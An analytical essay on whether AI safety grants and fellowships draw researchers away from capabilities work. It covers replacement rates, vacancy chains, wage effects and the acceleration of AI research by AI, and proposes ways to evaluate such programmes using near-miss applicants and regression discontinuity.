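Shares also make the timing of a departure matter. Anthropic employees must stay for six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leaving just before then is expensive, but an employee who leaves after several years keeps the vested shares and may be able to live on them.

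Capabilities researchers who can best afford to leave may least need a stipend, since they could live on their savings while doing safety research. They would find it harder to get colleagues and large amounts of computing power on their own. Funding safety organisations may therefore do more to attract experienced capabilities researchers than offering stipends.

There are few documented cases of someone leaving capabilities work because of a grant or fellowship. One MATS alumnus, a former machine learning engineer, thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in that job. This is unusually direct evidence of what someone gave up, but the job may have done little to advance AI capabilities, since many machine learning engineers adapt existing models for ordinary businesses. The two researchers in 80,000 Hours' guide who got seed money are a weaker case because they were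 already leaving their AI lab.

### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on capabilities before resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in a post that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. He accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI systems that improve themselves. The post drew more than 100 million views within days.

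Conviction seems to have mattered more to him than money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which may have made the decision easier.

Coxon decided to leave the AI industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* that two months later he was at Stanford arguing for slower AI development.

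Someone who leaves capabilities work does not necessarily join alignment research. Under the invented values used earlier, a year away from capabilities work is worth 0.1, plus whatever the person's campaigning achieves. If the same person took a grant for alignment research, the year would be worth 1.1, almost entirely because of the new research.

Other well-known departures came from safety teams. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that outside checks could change the companies' incentives. His move took safety research away from Anthropic but did not reduce its capabilities work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists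 earlier exits over safety that are just as mixed. Mrinank Sharma had worked on Anthropic's safeguards team. Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, but his next venture was another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

Most people who share these fears have stayed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but did not resign. Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. The replacement rate does not capture that worry because it does not measure how careful the new people are.

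A month after Coxon's resignation, Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, wrote an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) acknowledged real reasons to stay, including access to "vastly more information and resources than the public". But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He presented LawZero as an alternative and wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

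If the people who answer Bengio's call come mainly from safety teams, their moves will do little to reduce capabilities work. On the earlier values, moving someone from a safety team to LawZero would be worth 0.2, because the safety research they would give up is worth 0.8. Someone who shares Bengio's doubts might value that research at only 0.2, which would make the move worth 0.8. It is also too soon to judge the letter by how many people have left.

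Prominent capabilities researchers who leave their jobs tend to join competitors rather than move to safety work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, that John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and that a co-founder of Thinking Machines was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps to improve later AI. Others start companies, as David Silver did after leaving Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Alignment funders trying to recruit such people compete with these options as well as with their current jobs. News coverage is a poor guide to less famous engineers, however, some of whom may leave for grants without a public announcement.

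### People a grant may keep out

In a 2023 discussion about the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many individual safety researchers, a critic worried about the fund's ties to Anthropic. One of the fund's managers replied that a lack of grants was probably leading more researchers to work at Anthropic. There were few paid openings for independent safety research, and the manager knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job somewhere near safety. The manager also strongly suspected that many of the applicants the fund wanted to support but could not afford to would be much less likely to join such a company if they got a grant.

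This is an informed opinion, since the manager had recently handled more of the fund's AI safety applications than anyone else and had talked to many of the people involved. But the manager didn't count how many rejected applicants later joined capabilities teams, and people who run a fund have some reason to think well of its grants. The manager had also turned down an offer from Anthropic while working for the safety group now called METR, which is one example of an alternative keeping someone out of capabilities work.

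AI companies also employ safety researchers, so a grant that keeps someone out of a company may not be keeping them out of capabilities work. Suppose that without a grant, a fifth of applicants would join capabilities teams and the rest would join safety teams. Using the earlier values, a grant that keeps one applicant out for a year is worth 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.38. If half would join capabilities teams, it is worth 0.65. A funder would need to know which team each applicant would have joined, and the applicants might not know.

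Someone else in the discussion found it odd that anyone would want a job near safety if the job itself did no good, and asked whether better career advice would help. For people who had simply misjudged the job, advice would be much cheaper than a year's funding, but it would do little for someone who understood the job and needed an income.

The argument depended on money being scarce. With a larger budget, the manager expected to support more people who were still learning, and thought funding them was more likely to advance capabilities than funding people who could already get a job at Anthropic but chose not to. Safety funding has grown enormously since 2023, so the strongest candidates probably have other ways to stay in the field, and an additional grant probably does less to keep people out of capabilities work than it did then.

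### Fellows who go into capabilities work

Grants and fellowships can also lead people into capabilities work, by giving them skills and contacts that AI companies want. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, listed this among several criticisms of programmes that expand the field, and wrote that MATS considered them "real and important".

Estimates of how many fellows end up in capabilities work vary a lot:

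| People counted | Share in capabilities work |
|---|---|
| MATS alumni in an earlier survey | 3.7% |
| 72 MATS alumni in the 2024 survey | 1.4% |
| The same survey with two late answers | 4.1% |
| Fellows from nine programmes (Clay) | 4.5%, counting everyone at frontier companies outside safety teams |
| MATS alumni in either safety or capabilities jobs | about 11% |

The 1.4% represents one person. Two more alumni chose the capabilities category after the period covered by the main results. MATS thought adding only these two would be misleading, since other alumni had also answered late. An earlier version gave 7% because it wrongly included two people who had not completed the programme in time. Of the three remaining alumni, two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the same kind of work Coxon left, although one of them also worked on alignment. The third was working on start-ups intended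 to improve AI safety, which most people would not call capabilities work.

Even if the 72 were a random sample, finding one such person would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7.5%. The sample was not random, because 54% of alumni did not answer, and someone who had joined a pretraining team might well be reluctant to tell a safety fellowship about it. If a tenth of the alumni who did not answer were doing capabilities work, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

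Clay's figure, which represents around 30 people, comes from public profiles, so it does not depend on who answers a survey. Clay classified them quickly, with some help from AI tools, and described the results as directional. Some of the group presumably work in policy, security or sales, so the share doing capabilities work could be below 4.5%.

The 11% comes from a more recent comment by someone at MATS, who wrote that its career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security. If both figures define safety work roughly the same way, about 10% of all alumni are in capabilities, or around 45 of the 446 people MATS had supported by early 2026. That is far above the 2024 survey's result, perhaps because alumni have had more time to change jobs or because the data also cover people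 who don't answer surveys.

MATS's alumni survey from late 2025 does not show how many alumni work on capabilities, because the published results give the share of respondents at a "frontier lab" without separating capabilities teams from safety teams. In the latest cohort, all 18 respondents were in that category and 94% were also in the category for AI safety organisations, so the two overlap.

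Mentors' ratings give some idea of which fellows might leave safety work. In winter 2023–24, mentors scored each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk out of ten, where five meant someone who might change focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient. The median score was eight, and 15% of fellows scored below six. Of these less committed fellows, 63% had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of the others. A critic objected that many mentors had themselves chosen to work at such companies, so they were poor judges of whether others were going there for the prestige. MATS replied that mentors from these companies gave lower scores on average, 7.3 against 8.0. These mentors may have been stricter, or they may have attracted less committed fellows. The critic thought the second explanation much more likely.

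None of these figures shows how many people a fellowship *caused* to enter capabilities work. Suppose that 15 of 100 fellows would have entered it without the programme, and ten do so with it. The programme then reduced the number by five, but a survey of alumni would show only the ten. If only three would have entered it otherwise, the programme added seven. MATS's surveys of what fellows would have done instead do not help, because they asked about a single season and grouped capabilities with other technology jobs.

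### Whether the balance matters more than the pace

A common defence of fellowships is that the safety field, being small, gains more from each new person than the capabilities field does. A forum commenter illustrated one version of this argument with a made-up example of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If a programme adds 500 people to each side, the ratio falls to 7:1. On this view, the programme helps even though half of its graduates work on capabilities.

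Whether that is an improvement depends on why the ratio matters. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done another 100,000 researcher-years of work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, that takes ten years, and the safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. With 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, it takes about 9.5 years, and the safety researchers do nearly 14,300 researcher-years of work. That is 43% more safety research, but dangerous AI arrives almost six months sooner.

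Someone who mainly wants more safety research before dangerous AI arrives should accept that exchange, but someone who thinks governments need the time to write laws and negotiate treaties may not. In this example, the programme does more harm than good only if a year of delay, beyond the research done during it, is worth more than 9,000 researcher-years of safety research, nine times what the original field produces annually. That might still be reasonable to someone who expects most protection to come from politics, or who thinks the extra researchers would mostly repeat each other's work.

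The example probably exaggerates the lost time, because capabilities research also needs computing power, and 5% more researchers without 5% more computing power would speed it up by less than 5%. The even split is also pessimistic. If 1,000 graduates split eight to one in favour of safety, as MATS's career data suggest, the ratio would fall to about 5.4:1 and dangerous AI would arrive only about 40 days sooner.

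Safety research can also advance capabilities. The Long-Term Future Fund manager thought this effect was small, and guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps by accident. At that rate, 500 new safety researchers would speed up capabilities as much as 50 capabilities researchers would, leaving the ratio close to 7:1. Another commenter was more concerned, because safety methods that work well enough to get today's models released, but would fail on much smarter ones, could speed up AI without making it safe in the end. If most funded research is like this, many of the 500 belong on the capabilities side of the ratio.

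The person at MATS who gave the eight-to-one figure thought that one typical new safety researcher might offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten was also plausible. The simple ratio implies ten, since adding one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers keeps a 10:1 ratio unchanged. If a year of safety research is worth 1, a year of capabilities work is worth −0.01 or −0.1 under these estimates, much closer to zero than the −0.5 in the earlier examples. If others replace 80% of the lost capabilities work, moving someone from capabilities to safety for a year is then worth 1.002 or 1.02, compared with 0.95 for recruiting from another field. So anyone who defends fellowships in this way should also expect little extra benefit from recruiting capabilities researchers.

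Counting people also treats every capabilities researcher as equally important, when a few have mattered far more than the rest. One participant in the forum discussion argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people to worry about AI risk, and that those efforts had probably done great harm if they are held responsible for these companies. Others replied that the efforts deserve credit for a large community of people who take the risks seriously. They also expected such efforts to speed up AI much less from now on, because the field attracts so much money and talent anyway. If they are right, the greatest danger came from one unusually influential founder, and a survey showing that 1%, 4% or even 10% of alumni work on capabilities would have been little help in predicting it.

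## Whether someone else takes over the work left behind

When a researcher leaves a job to take up a grant, the employer often hires someone else, who leaves another job in turn. After several such moves, the work that goes undone can be in a different category from the grantee's old job. A funder that looks only at the first move can therefore misjudge what work goes undone because of its grant.

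Sociologists call such a sequence a vacancy chain. Harrison White developed the idea in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), a book about how vacancies move through organisations as people leave one post for another. Researchers have since applied it to housing markets and to hermit crabs moving into empty shells.

### One grant and three hires

Suppose a new safety organisation uses a grant to hire a researcher from an established safety group. The group replaces the researcher with a machine learning graduate who would otherwise have joined a capabilities team at an AI company. The company hires a data scientist from a supermarket chain instead, and the supermarket does not replace the data scientist.

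The values below are invented and use the same scale as before. The researcher's work on the old project was worth 0.8 a year, and the less experienced graduate's work on it is worth 0.6 a year. The company's post is worth −0.5 a year, whoever fills it.

| Employer | What changes | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| New safety organisation | Gains the researcher | +1 |
| Established safety group | Has the graduate instead of the researcher | −0.2 |
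| AI company | Has the data scientist instead of the graduate | 0 |
| Supermarket chain | Loses the data scientist | −0.1 |
| Total | | 0.7 |

The funder's records would list the researcher as coming from another safety project. The grant would have been worth only 0.2 if nobody had taken over that project, but it is worth 0.7 because the group could hire a graduate. The final source is data science at a supermarket. The AI company in the chain does as much capabilities work as before.

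The total depends heavily on where the chain ends. If the company can't replace the graduate, capabilities work loses a year valued at −0.5, and the total rises to 1.3. If the company hires from a second safety group, which can't replace the person it loses, that group loses 0.8 and the total is 0. The formula for valuing a grant stops at the first replacement, so it would give 0.8 in all three cases.

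Most vacancy chains are short. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) found that about 45% of hires in the United States replace someone who quit. In the paper's labour market model, the share is about half, so each new post leads to about two hires on average, one for the post itself and one replacement further along the chain. These figures cover all kinds of jobs, and AI specialists may be harder to replace than most workers.

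Employers refill posts partly because creating them was expensive, and the equipment and the place in the organisation are still there after someone quits. To match the American data, Elsby and colleagues had to assume that creating a post costs up to thirty times the usual estimates of hiring costs. An engineer's post on a team that trains models is probably like this, since it comes with computing power, code and colleagues who depend on the results. A safety researcher living on a personal grant may leave no post behind, so the replacement rate for independent projects is probably low.

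In the same model, people move to employers that can offer them more, and a chain ends when someone unemployed takes the job or the last employer chooses not to replace the person who left. So the loss tends to fall on employers that already struggled to justify the post. For alignment grants, that could more often be a university department with a hiring freeze than an AI company. Chains in the model also shorten in recessions, so they may be longer than usual while AI companies are hiring quickly.

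### What happened when energy research grew

The closest study of this question in another field is Popp and Newell's (2009) working paper on energy research, the basis for Popp's column on the subject. Climate models had assumed either a fixed supply of research labour or no displacement, and Popp and Newell tested both assumptions on American data.

They first asked whether an industry's total research spending changed when companies across the economy spent more on energy research. Their main sample covered 16 industries from 1983 to 1997, and they accounted for each industry's output, previous research spending and government funding. In industries that devoted less than 5% of their research to energy, such as food and textiles, total research spending did not measurably change. Energy research apparently did not draw money away from unrelated industries, which might have happened if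 the supply of research were fixed.

Total research spending did not measurably change in the energy-intensive industries either. That is more worrying there, because an oil company that spends an extra dollar on solar research should spend a dollar more on research in total, unless it cuts something else. However, each industry does only part of the economy's energy research. Oil refining had the largest share, about 27%, and in most versions of the analysis the results were compatible with an increase of that size. Popp and Newell called the evidence for these industries ambiguous.

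Popp and Newell then looked at individual companies, 31 working on alternative energy and 13 working on cars, using patents filed between 1970 and 1999 as a proxy for research. Among the alternative-energy companies, each new energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of another kind, which would mean that the new research displaced an equal amount of other research. But this result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and they described the evidence as mixed. They found no significant displacement among the car companies, though they had less confidence in that result because the sample was smaller.

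Money may explain the difference. A company with plenty of cash can pursue every project it expects to be profitable, while a company short of cash has to drop one to start another. The alternative-energy companies patented more after their sales rose, which suggests they had good ideas they couldn't afford to pursue before. The car companies were larger and showed no such pattern. Financially, leading AI companies are more like the car companies, and small safety nonprofits are more like the alternative-energy companies, so abandoned safety projects may be less likely to continue than abandoned capabilities projects.

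Patent counts for one company also don't capture work that moves elsewhere. If an oil company drops a drilling project and a rival completes it, the data show full displacement even though the project was still done. Earlier studies that Popp and Newell cite also disagree. A 2003 survey found that most Austrian firms cancelled or postponed other projects to do environmental research after new rules on solvent emissions, but a 2007 study found little sign that American government spending on energy research displaced other research.

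To judge whether the displaced research was worth less than the new research, Popp and Newell counted how often later patents cited each patent. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so the comparison allowed for the year of application and the type of technology. They also measured how widely each patent was useful:

generality = 1 − Σ *s*ⱼ²

Here *s*ⱼ is the share of a patent's citations that come from technology class *j*. A patent cited by only one class scores 0, and one cited equally by four classes scores 0.75.

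Alternative-energy patents were 15% more likely to be cited than other patents from the same companies, and energy patents from car companies were 53% more likely. Both kinds were also more general. But companies don't drop projects at random, so a comparison with their average patent doesn't show whether they gave up less useful work for more useful work. Among 12 refiners, alternative-energy patents were only 7% more likely to be cited than patents on refining, the work they probably displaced most, and that gap could be due to chance. An alignment funder would make the same mistake by comparing a grantee's new paper with the average paper in their old field, because the project they dropped might have been one of the best.

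It is uncertain even whether refining was the work displaced. Refining's share of the refiners' patents tended to fall when alternative energy's share rose, with a correlation of −0.70. But shares must add up to 100%, so a rise in one forces a fall elsewhere. The numbers of patents in the two categories were weakly positively correlated.

### When the money goes into higher pay

If a field cannot train researchers quickly, extra funding may mostly raise the pay of those it already has. Goolsbee (1998) made this argument about American public research spending in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Goolsbee pointed out that most research money goes to salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists in the short run.

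Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, and a funder adds $5 million to the $20 million that employers already spend on them. If equally good people are available at the same cost, the money pays for 25 more. If the number of researchers cannot change, employers outbid one another until each researcher costs $250,000. If every 1% rise in pay attracts 0.5% more researchers, pay rises by about 16% and the field gains about eight people.

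Using wage survey data, Goolsbee found that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such increase, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on a plan to give universities more research money. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising in every field. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, a funder that expected to add 25 researchers would add only 17 to 19.

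Higher pay also affects employers who receive none of the funding. If government contracts make electrical engineers more expensive, a computer manufacturer without a contract gets less research for the same budget. Similarly, large alignment grants could make machine learning researchers more expensive for universities and for safety groups without a grant. AI companies would also pay more, but they can afford it much more easily.

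Popp and Newell later found that unrelated industries kept up their research spending. That could be consistent with this result because they measured dollars, and if wages had risen, the same spending would have paid for less research. In the column, Popp used Goolsbee's result to argue for steady, gradual increases in research funding instead of surges, because gradual growth gives people a reason to train. Alignment funding has recently grown more like a surge.

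A funder would mainly push up the pay of mentors and experienced researchers, who are scarcer than newcomers. The problem is probably much smaller for newcomers, since applications to MATS rose fivefold without an increase in the stipend.

AI research also spends a larger share of its money on computing than most of the research Goolsbee studied. Computing accounts for nearly half the cost of an Anthropic fellow. Money spent on computing can't raise researchers' pay, so the loss on a grant with a large computing budget should be smaller than Goolsbee's figures imply.

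### Replacing someone at an AI company

AI companies have the money to fill a vacancy quickly and to raise the salary if candidates turn down the first offer. Many people also want to work there, including some who would rather do safety research. For an ordinary engineering job, the 80% replacement rate in the earlier examples could well be too low.

But a company with a large budget can still have a low replacement rate. If it can afford to hire every candidate who meets its standard, it has no acceptable candidates waiting for a vacancy. When an engineer leaves, the next good applicant would have been hired anyway, so the company stays one person short. Replacement is high when there are more capable candidates than posts. Employers should know which situation they are in, since they know whether they have recently turned away someone they wanted.

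Senior researchers are the clearest case of scarce people. Few have led the training of a very large model, and a company that loses one may recruit another from a rival. This fills the first company's gap but leaves the rival with the same one. However often companies hire from one another, the industry has one fewer person with the skill. Someone who worries about the total pace of AI development should therefore use the industry-wide replacement rate, which can be much lower than the rate at any one company.

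When a senior researcher leaves capabilities work, promoting a deputy reduces the loss to that work. Suppose the senior researcher's year of capabilities work is valued at −2. The deputy takes over and does three-quarters as much, and a graduate does the deputy's old job equally well. Capabilities work then loses a quarter of the senior researcher's contribution, so the replacement rate is 75%. The rate would be much lower if that contribution came from ideas that no deputy would have had.

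A vacancy also takes up a larger share of a shorter grant. If a post stays empty for three months, the company loses a quarter of the work during a one-year grant but 5% during a five-year one.

### When AI does part of the research

AI models now do some of the research at AI companies, which could make one person's departure matter more or less. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

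Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers faster, and that after accounting for this, AI contributed less than half of the speed-up.

Progress also depends on computing, so AI has to speed up researchers much more than it speeds up progress overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace may take a roughly tenfold increase in research labour, though the figure could be much higher or lower. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) The effect of a researcher's departure depends on whether the extra labour can replace researchers or needs them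 to be useful.

If AI multiplies what each researcher does, losing one of 1,000 researchers still removes 0.1% of the labour. Because progress is twice as fast, the company loses about twice as much progress as it used to. If AI instead works alongside people as extra staff, the same researcher is only 0.01% of the labour. The company then loses about a fifth as much progress as it used to, since the researcher's share is a tenth as large and the pace has doubled.

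AI probably makes some departing staff matter more and others easier to replace, depending on their jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. The people who handle those parts are therefore likely to matter more than before. Routine engineering is easier to hand over. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with one of two AI models. Those with the newer model needed only about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. A colleague with such a tool could take over much of a departing engineer's work, but perhaps only by dropping other work, since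 the company would already have found uses for the time saved.

AI assistance changes the value of a grant most when the researcher is hard to replace. The table uses the invented values from earlier, in which funded research is worth 1 and a year of capabilities work is worth −0.5 before any effect of AI.

| Effect of AI on one departure | Others do 80% of the work | Others do 20% of the work |
|---|---|---|
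| None | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Twice the loss to the company | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| A fifth of the loss | 1.02 | 1.08 |

The value stays between 1.02 and 1.2 for an engineer the company can easily replace, but ranges from 1.08 to 1.8 for a researcher with rare skills. A funder would therefore need to know whether AI has made that researcher more or less important.

Computing provides a further kind of replacement that involves no new hire. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

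labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If 1% of the researchers leave and computing power stays the same, progress slows by only about 0.55%, because the remaining researchers can run more experiments on the machines the others were using. If AI also gives a company more good ideas than it has machines to test them, a colleague's next experiment could replace the departing researcher's on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR examined possible bottlenecks of this kind, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

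Researchers who leave also lose access to the company's internal models. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report that these models make them about 12 times as productive. If the models available outside help less, the same person would produce less in a year on a grant than in a year at the company. A funder that judged the person by their recent output would then overestimate the value of the new research.

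## How the source of funded effort can be measured

Comparing grant recipients with similar people who had no grant can show what work the grant displaced. AI safety programmes have published almost no such comparisons. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes that bring people into the field, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI tools to find what each had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

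| What the programmes published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the main figure | 2 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants, as MATS did with its fellows. Many published a percentage without the number of people behind it. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp was the only programme to publish a full outside assessment. The assessors warned that some people who seemed to move into safety research because of the camp might have done so without it.

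In Thomas-Walters's view, a programme that places someone in a safety job makes the field larger only if that person would not have got there anyway and the post would not have gone to someone equally good. Rejected applicants can help to test the first condition, but testing the second means asking employers.

### What near-miss applicants did next

A near-miss applicant is someone whose score fell just below a programme's line for acceptance. Near-misses applied for the same places at the same time as the people who got in, and their applications were almost as strong. Their next steps are therefore a reasonable estimate of what the successful applicants would have done without a place. All 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each could make this comparison.

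This method works best if small differences in score mean little, which seems to be true in AI safety. When a senior researcher revisited earlier ratings of 60 junior researchers, the average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten. An applicant who scored half a point below the cutoff could easily have scored above it on another day.

Economists have used a similar comparison to find out where a programme's participants came from. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2015) studied Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families, using an experiment that offered places by lottery. Of the children without an offer, 31.5% went to another preschool, compared with 8.3% of those with an offer. The offer raised attendance at Head Start by about 69 percentage points and lowered attendance at other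 preschools by 23, so 34% of the children it drew in would otherwise have gone to another preschool, and the rest would have stayed at home.

The same calculation works for grants. Let *f* be the share of funded applicants in a category of work at some later date, and *n* the share of near-misses in it. The share of the gain in safety researchers that came from category *k* is:

(*n*ₖ − *f*ₖ) / (*f*ₛ − *n*ₛ)

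The subscript *s* stands for safety research. The numerator is how much the grant reduced the number of people in category *k*, and the denominator is how much it increased the number in safety research.

Here is an invented example, with everyone's work recorded eighteen months after the decision:

| Work after eighteen months | Funded | Near-miss | Difference | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
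| Safety research | 80% | 50% | +30 points | – |
| Capabilities work | 4% | 12% | −8 points | 27% |
| Everything else | 16% | 38% | −22 points | 73% |

A funder could truthfully report that 80% of its grantees work on safety, even though 50% of its grantees would have done so anyway. The gain is 30 percentage points. Of that gain, 27% came from capabilities work and 73% from elsewhere.

With the invented values used earlier, 100 such grantees would add 8 × 1.1 + 22 × 0.95 = 29.7 a year through people who would not otherwise have worked in AI safety. The 50 who would have worked in it anyway would add another 10 if the grant moved each of them to a somewhat better project, and nothing if they continued the same work.

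The date of the comparison changes what it measures. During a full-time grant, all the funded people are doing safety research, so the near-misses' work in those months is a direct estimate of what the funded people would otherwise have done. If the near-misses' work was divided then as it is in the table, half of the displaced work would be safety research, 12% capabilities work and 38% something else. A comparison eighteen months later shows the effect on careers, which matters more for a short fellowship.

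The formula also assumes that the grant moves people only into safety research. Kline and Walters could reasonably assume that no family would respond to a Head Start offer by switching from home care to a rival preschool. But a safety fellowship can also lead people into capabilities work. Suppose it moves ten people in every hundred from capabilities work into safety, but also leads two from other fields into capabilities work. The table would be the same, and the formula would give 27%, although a third of the gain in safety came from capabilities work. The 8-point fall would still be the correct net effect on capabilities work.

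### Moves between safety projects

If all safety research is put in a single category, the data cannot show whether the 50 grantees who would have worked in safety anyway changed what they worked on. Some may have kept the same project under a new funder, while others may have switched from interpretability to testing ways of monitoring AI systems. Both groups would count as "safety" before and after the grant.

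Publications can reveal some of these moves. An evaluator could sort each person's papers from the two years before and after the decision into narrow topics, and compare funded applicants with near-misses. Suppose both groups had similar topics beforehand, and later papers divided like this:

| Topic of later safety papers | Funded | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, the subject of the grant | 60% | 45% |
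| Interpretability | 25% | 30% |
| Theory | 15% | 25% |

The grant raised the share of papers on monitoring by 15 points. By the same formula, a third of that increase came from interpretability and two-thirds from theory. If monitoring had made up 20% of the funded group's earlier papers, a before-and-after comparison would have put the grant's effect at 40 points, even though most of that rise would have happened anyway.

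Research on other funding calls shows that the measured effect of funding can depend on the comparison group. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* compares scientists who won American energy grants with similar scientists who did not. After funding, the winners' publications moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract newcomers. But when the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued calls on set topics, funded and rejected applicants both moved towards those topics more than scientists who had not applied, with no significant difference between the two groups of applicants.

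One explanation is that the Swedish applicants were already changing direction and applied for that reason. If so, comparing grantees with people who never applied credits the grant with a change that came before it. Another is that writing the proposal drew them towards the topic. Comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed funding would not detect that effect, because both groups wrote proposals. An alignment call that persuades 700 unsuccessful applicants to read about the subject might have a similar undetected effect.

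Tracing should also continue after a grant ends. The Research on Research Institute followed scientists' publications before, during and after targeted grants and found no lasting shift in topic, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*. An evaluator who stopped tracing when the grant ended could mistake a temporary change of topic for a permanent one.

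An evaluator who traces only where researchers publish, and not their topics, can mistake a change of venue for a change of field. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) examined 63,000 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. It found that established researchers had shifted towards general machine learning conferences, more because publishing habits had changed than because the researchers had taken up new topics.

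Jurgens had a language model sort the papers by title and abstract, without seeing where they had appeared, and checked the model's labels against 402 assigned by hand. At general machine learning conferences, about 79% of the papers it labelled as language research were labelled correctly. Distinguishing safety research from capabilities research would probably be harder.

The bigger limitation is that people can stop publishing. Jurgens began with 5,403 established authors and dropped 1,222 of them (23%) because they had no language paper in the later period. In a study of safety grants, the equivalent group would include people who had joined capabilities teams that keep their research secret. An evaluator who dropped them would undercount the moves that many funders care about most, and so needs to combine publication records with job histories.

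### Comparing people on either side of the line

Accepted and rejected applicants differ more the further they are from the acceptance line. The person ranked first probably has more safety experience than the person ranked 300th, so comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would count differences that existed before the programme as effects of it.

Regression discontinuity is a method for removing those differences. An evaluator relates what people did afterwards to their application scores, and looks for a sudden jump at the line. In its simplest form:

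outcome = *a* + *b* × accepted + *c* × score + error

Here "accepted" is 1 for applicants who got in and 0 for everyone else. The term *c* captures the gradual tendency of better applicants to end up in safety research whether or not they are accepted, and *b* is the jump at the acceptance cutoff. Nothing else about the applicants should change abruptly at the cutoff, so *b* estimates the effect of acceptance. Repeating the calculation for capabilities work and for other fields gives the decreases needed for the formula.

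The method is easiest to use when a funder ranks applicants and funds them in order until the money runs out. The Dutch Research Council did this for a grant that let early-career researchers work abroad. Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, found that the grant had no significant effect on whether people left academia. A funder that only counted how many grantees were still in research could easily have concluded that the grant had kept them there.

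MATS has no single line like this, because each group of mentors ranks its own applicants. The NIH poses a similar problem for researchers, because its units fund different numbers of proposals. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) measured every score as a distance from the relevant unit's own line, which let them combine dozens of lines in one analysis. They also suggested checking whether winning a grant appears to affect what people published *before* they applied, which would mean the comparison is flawed.

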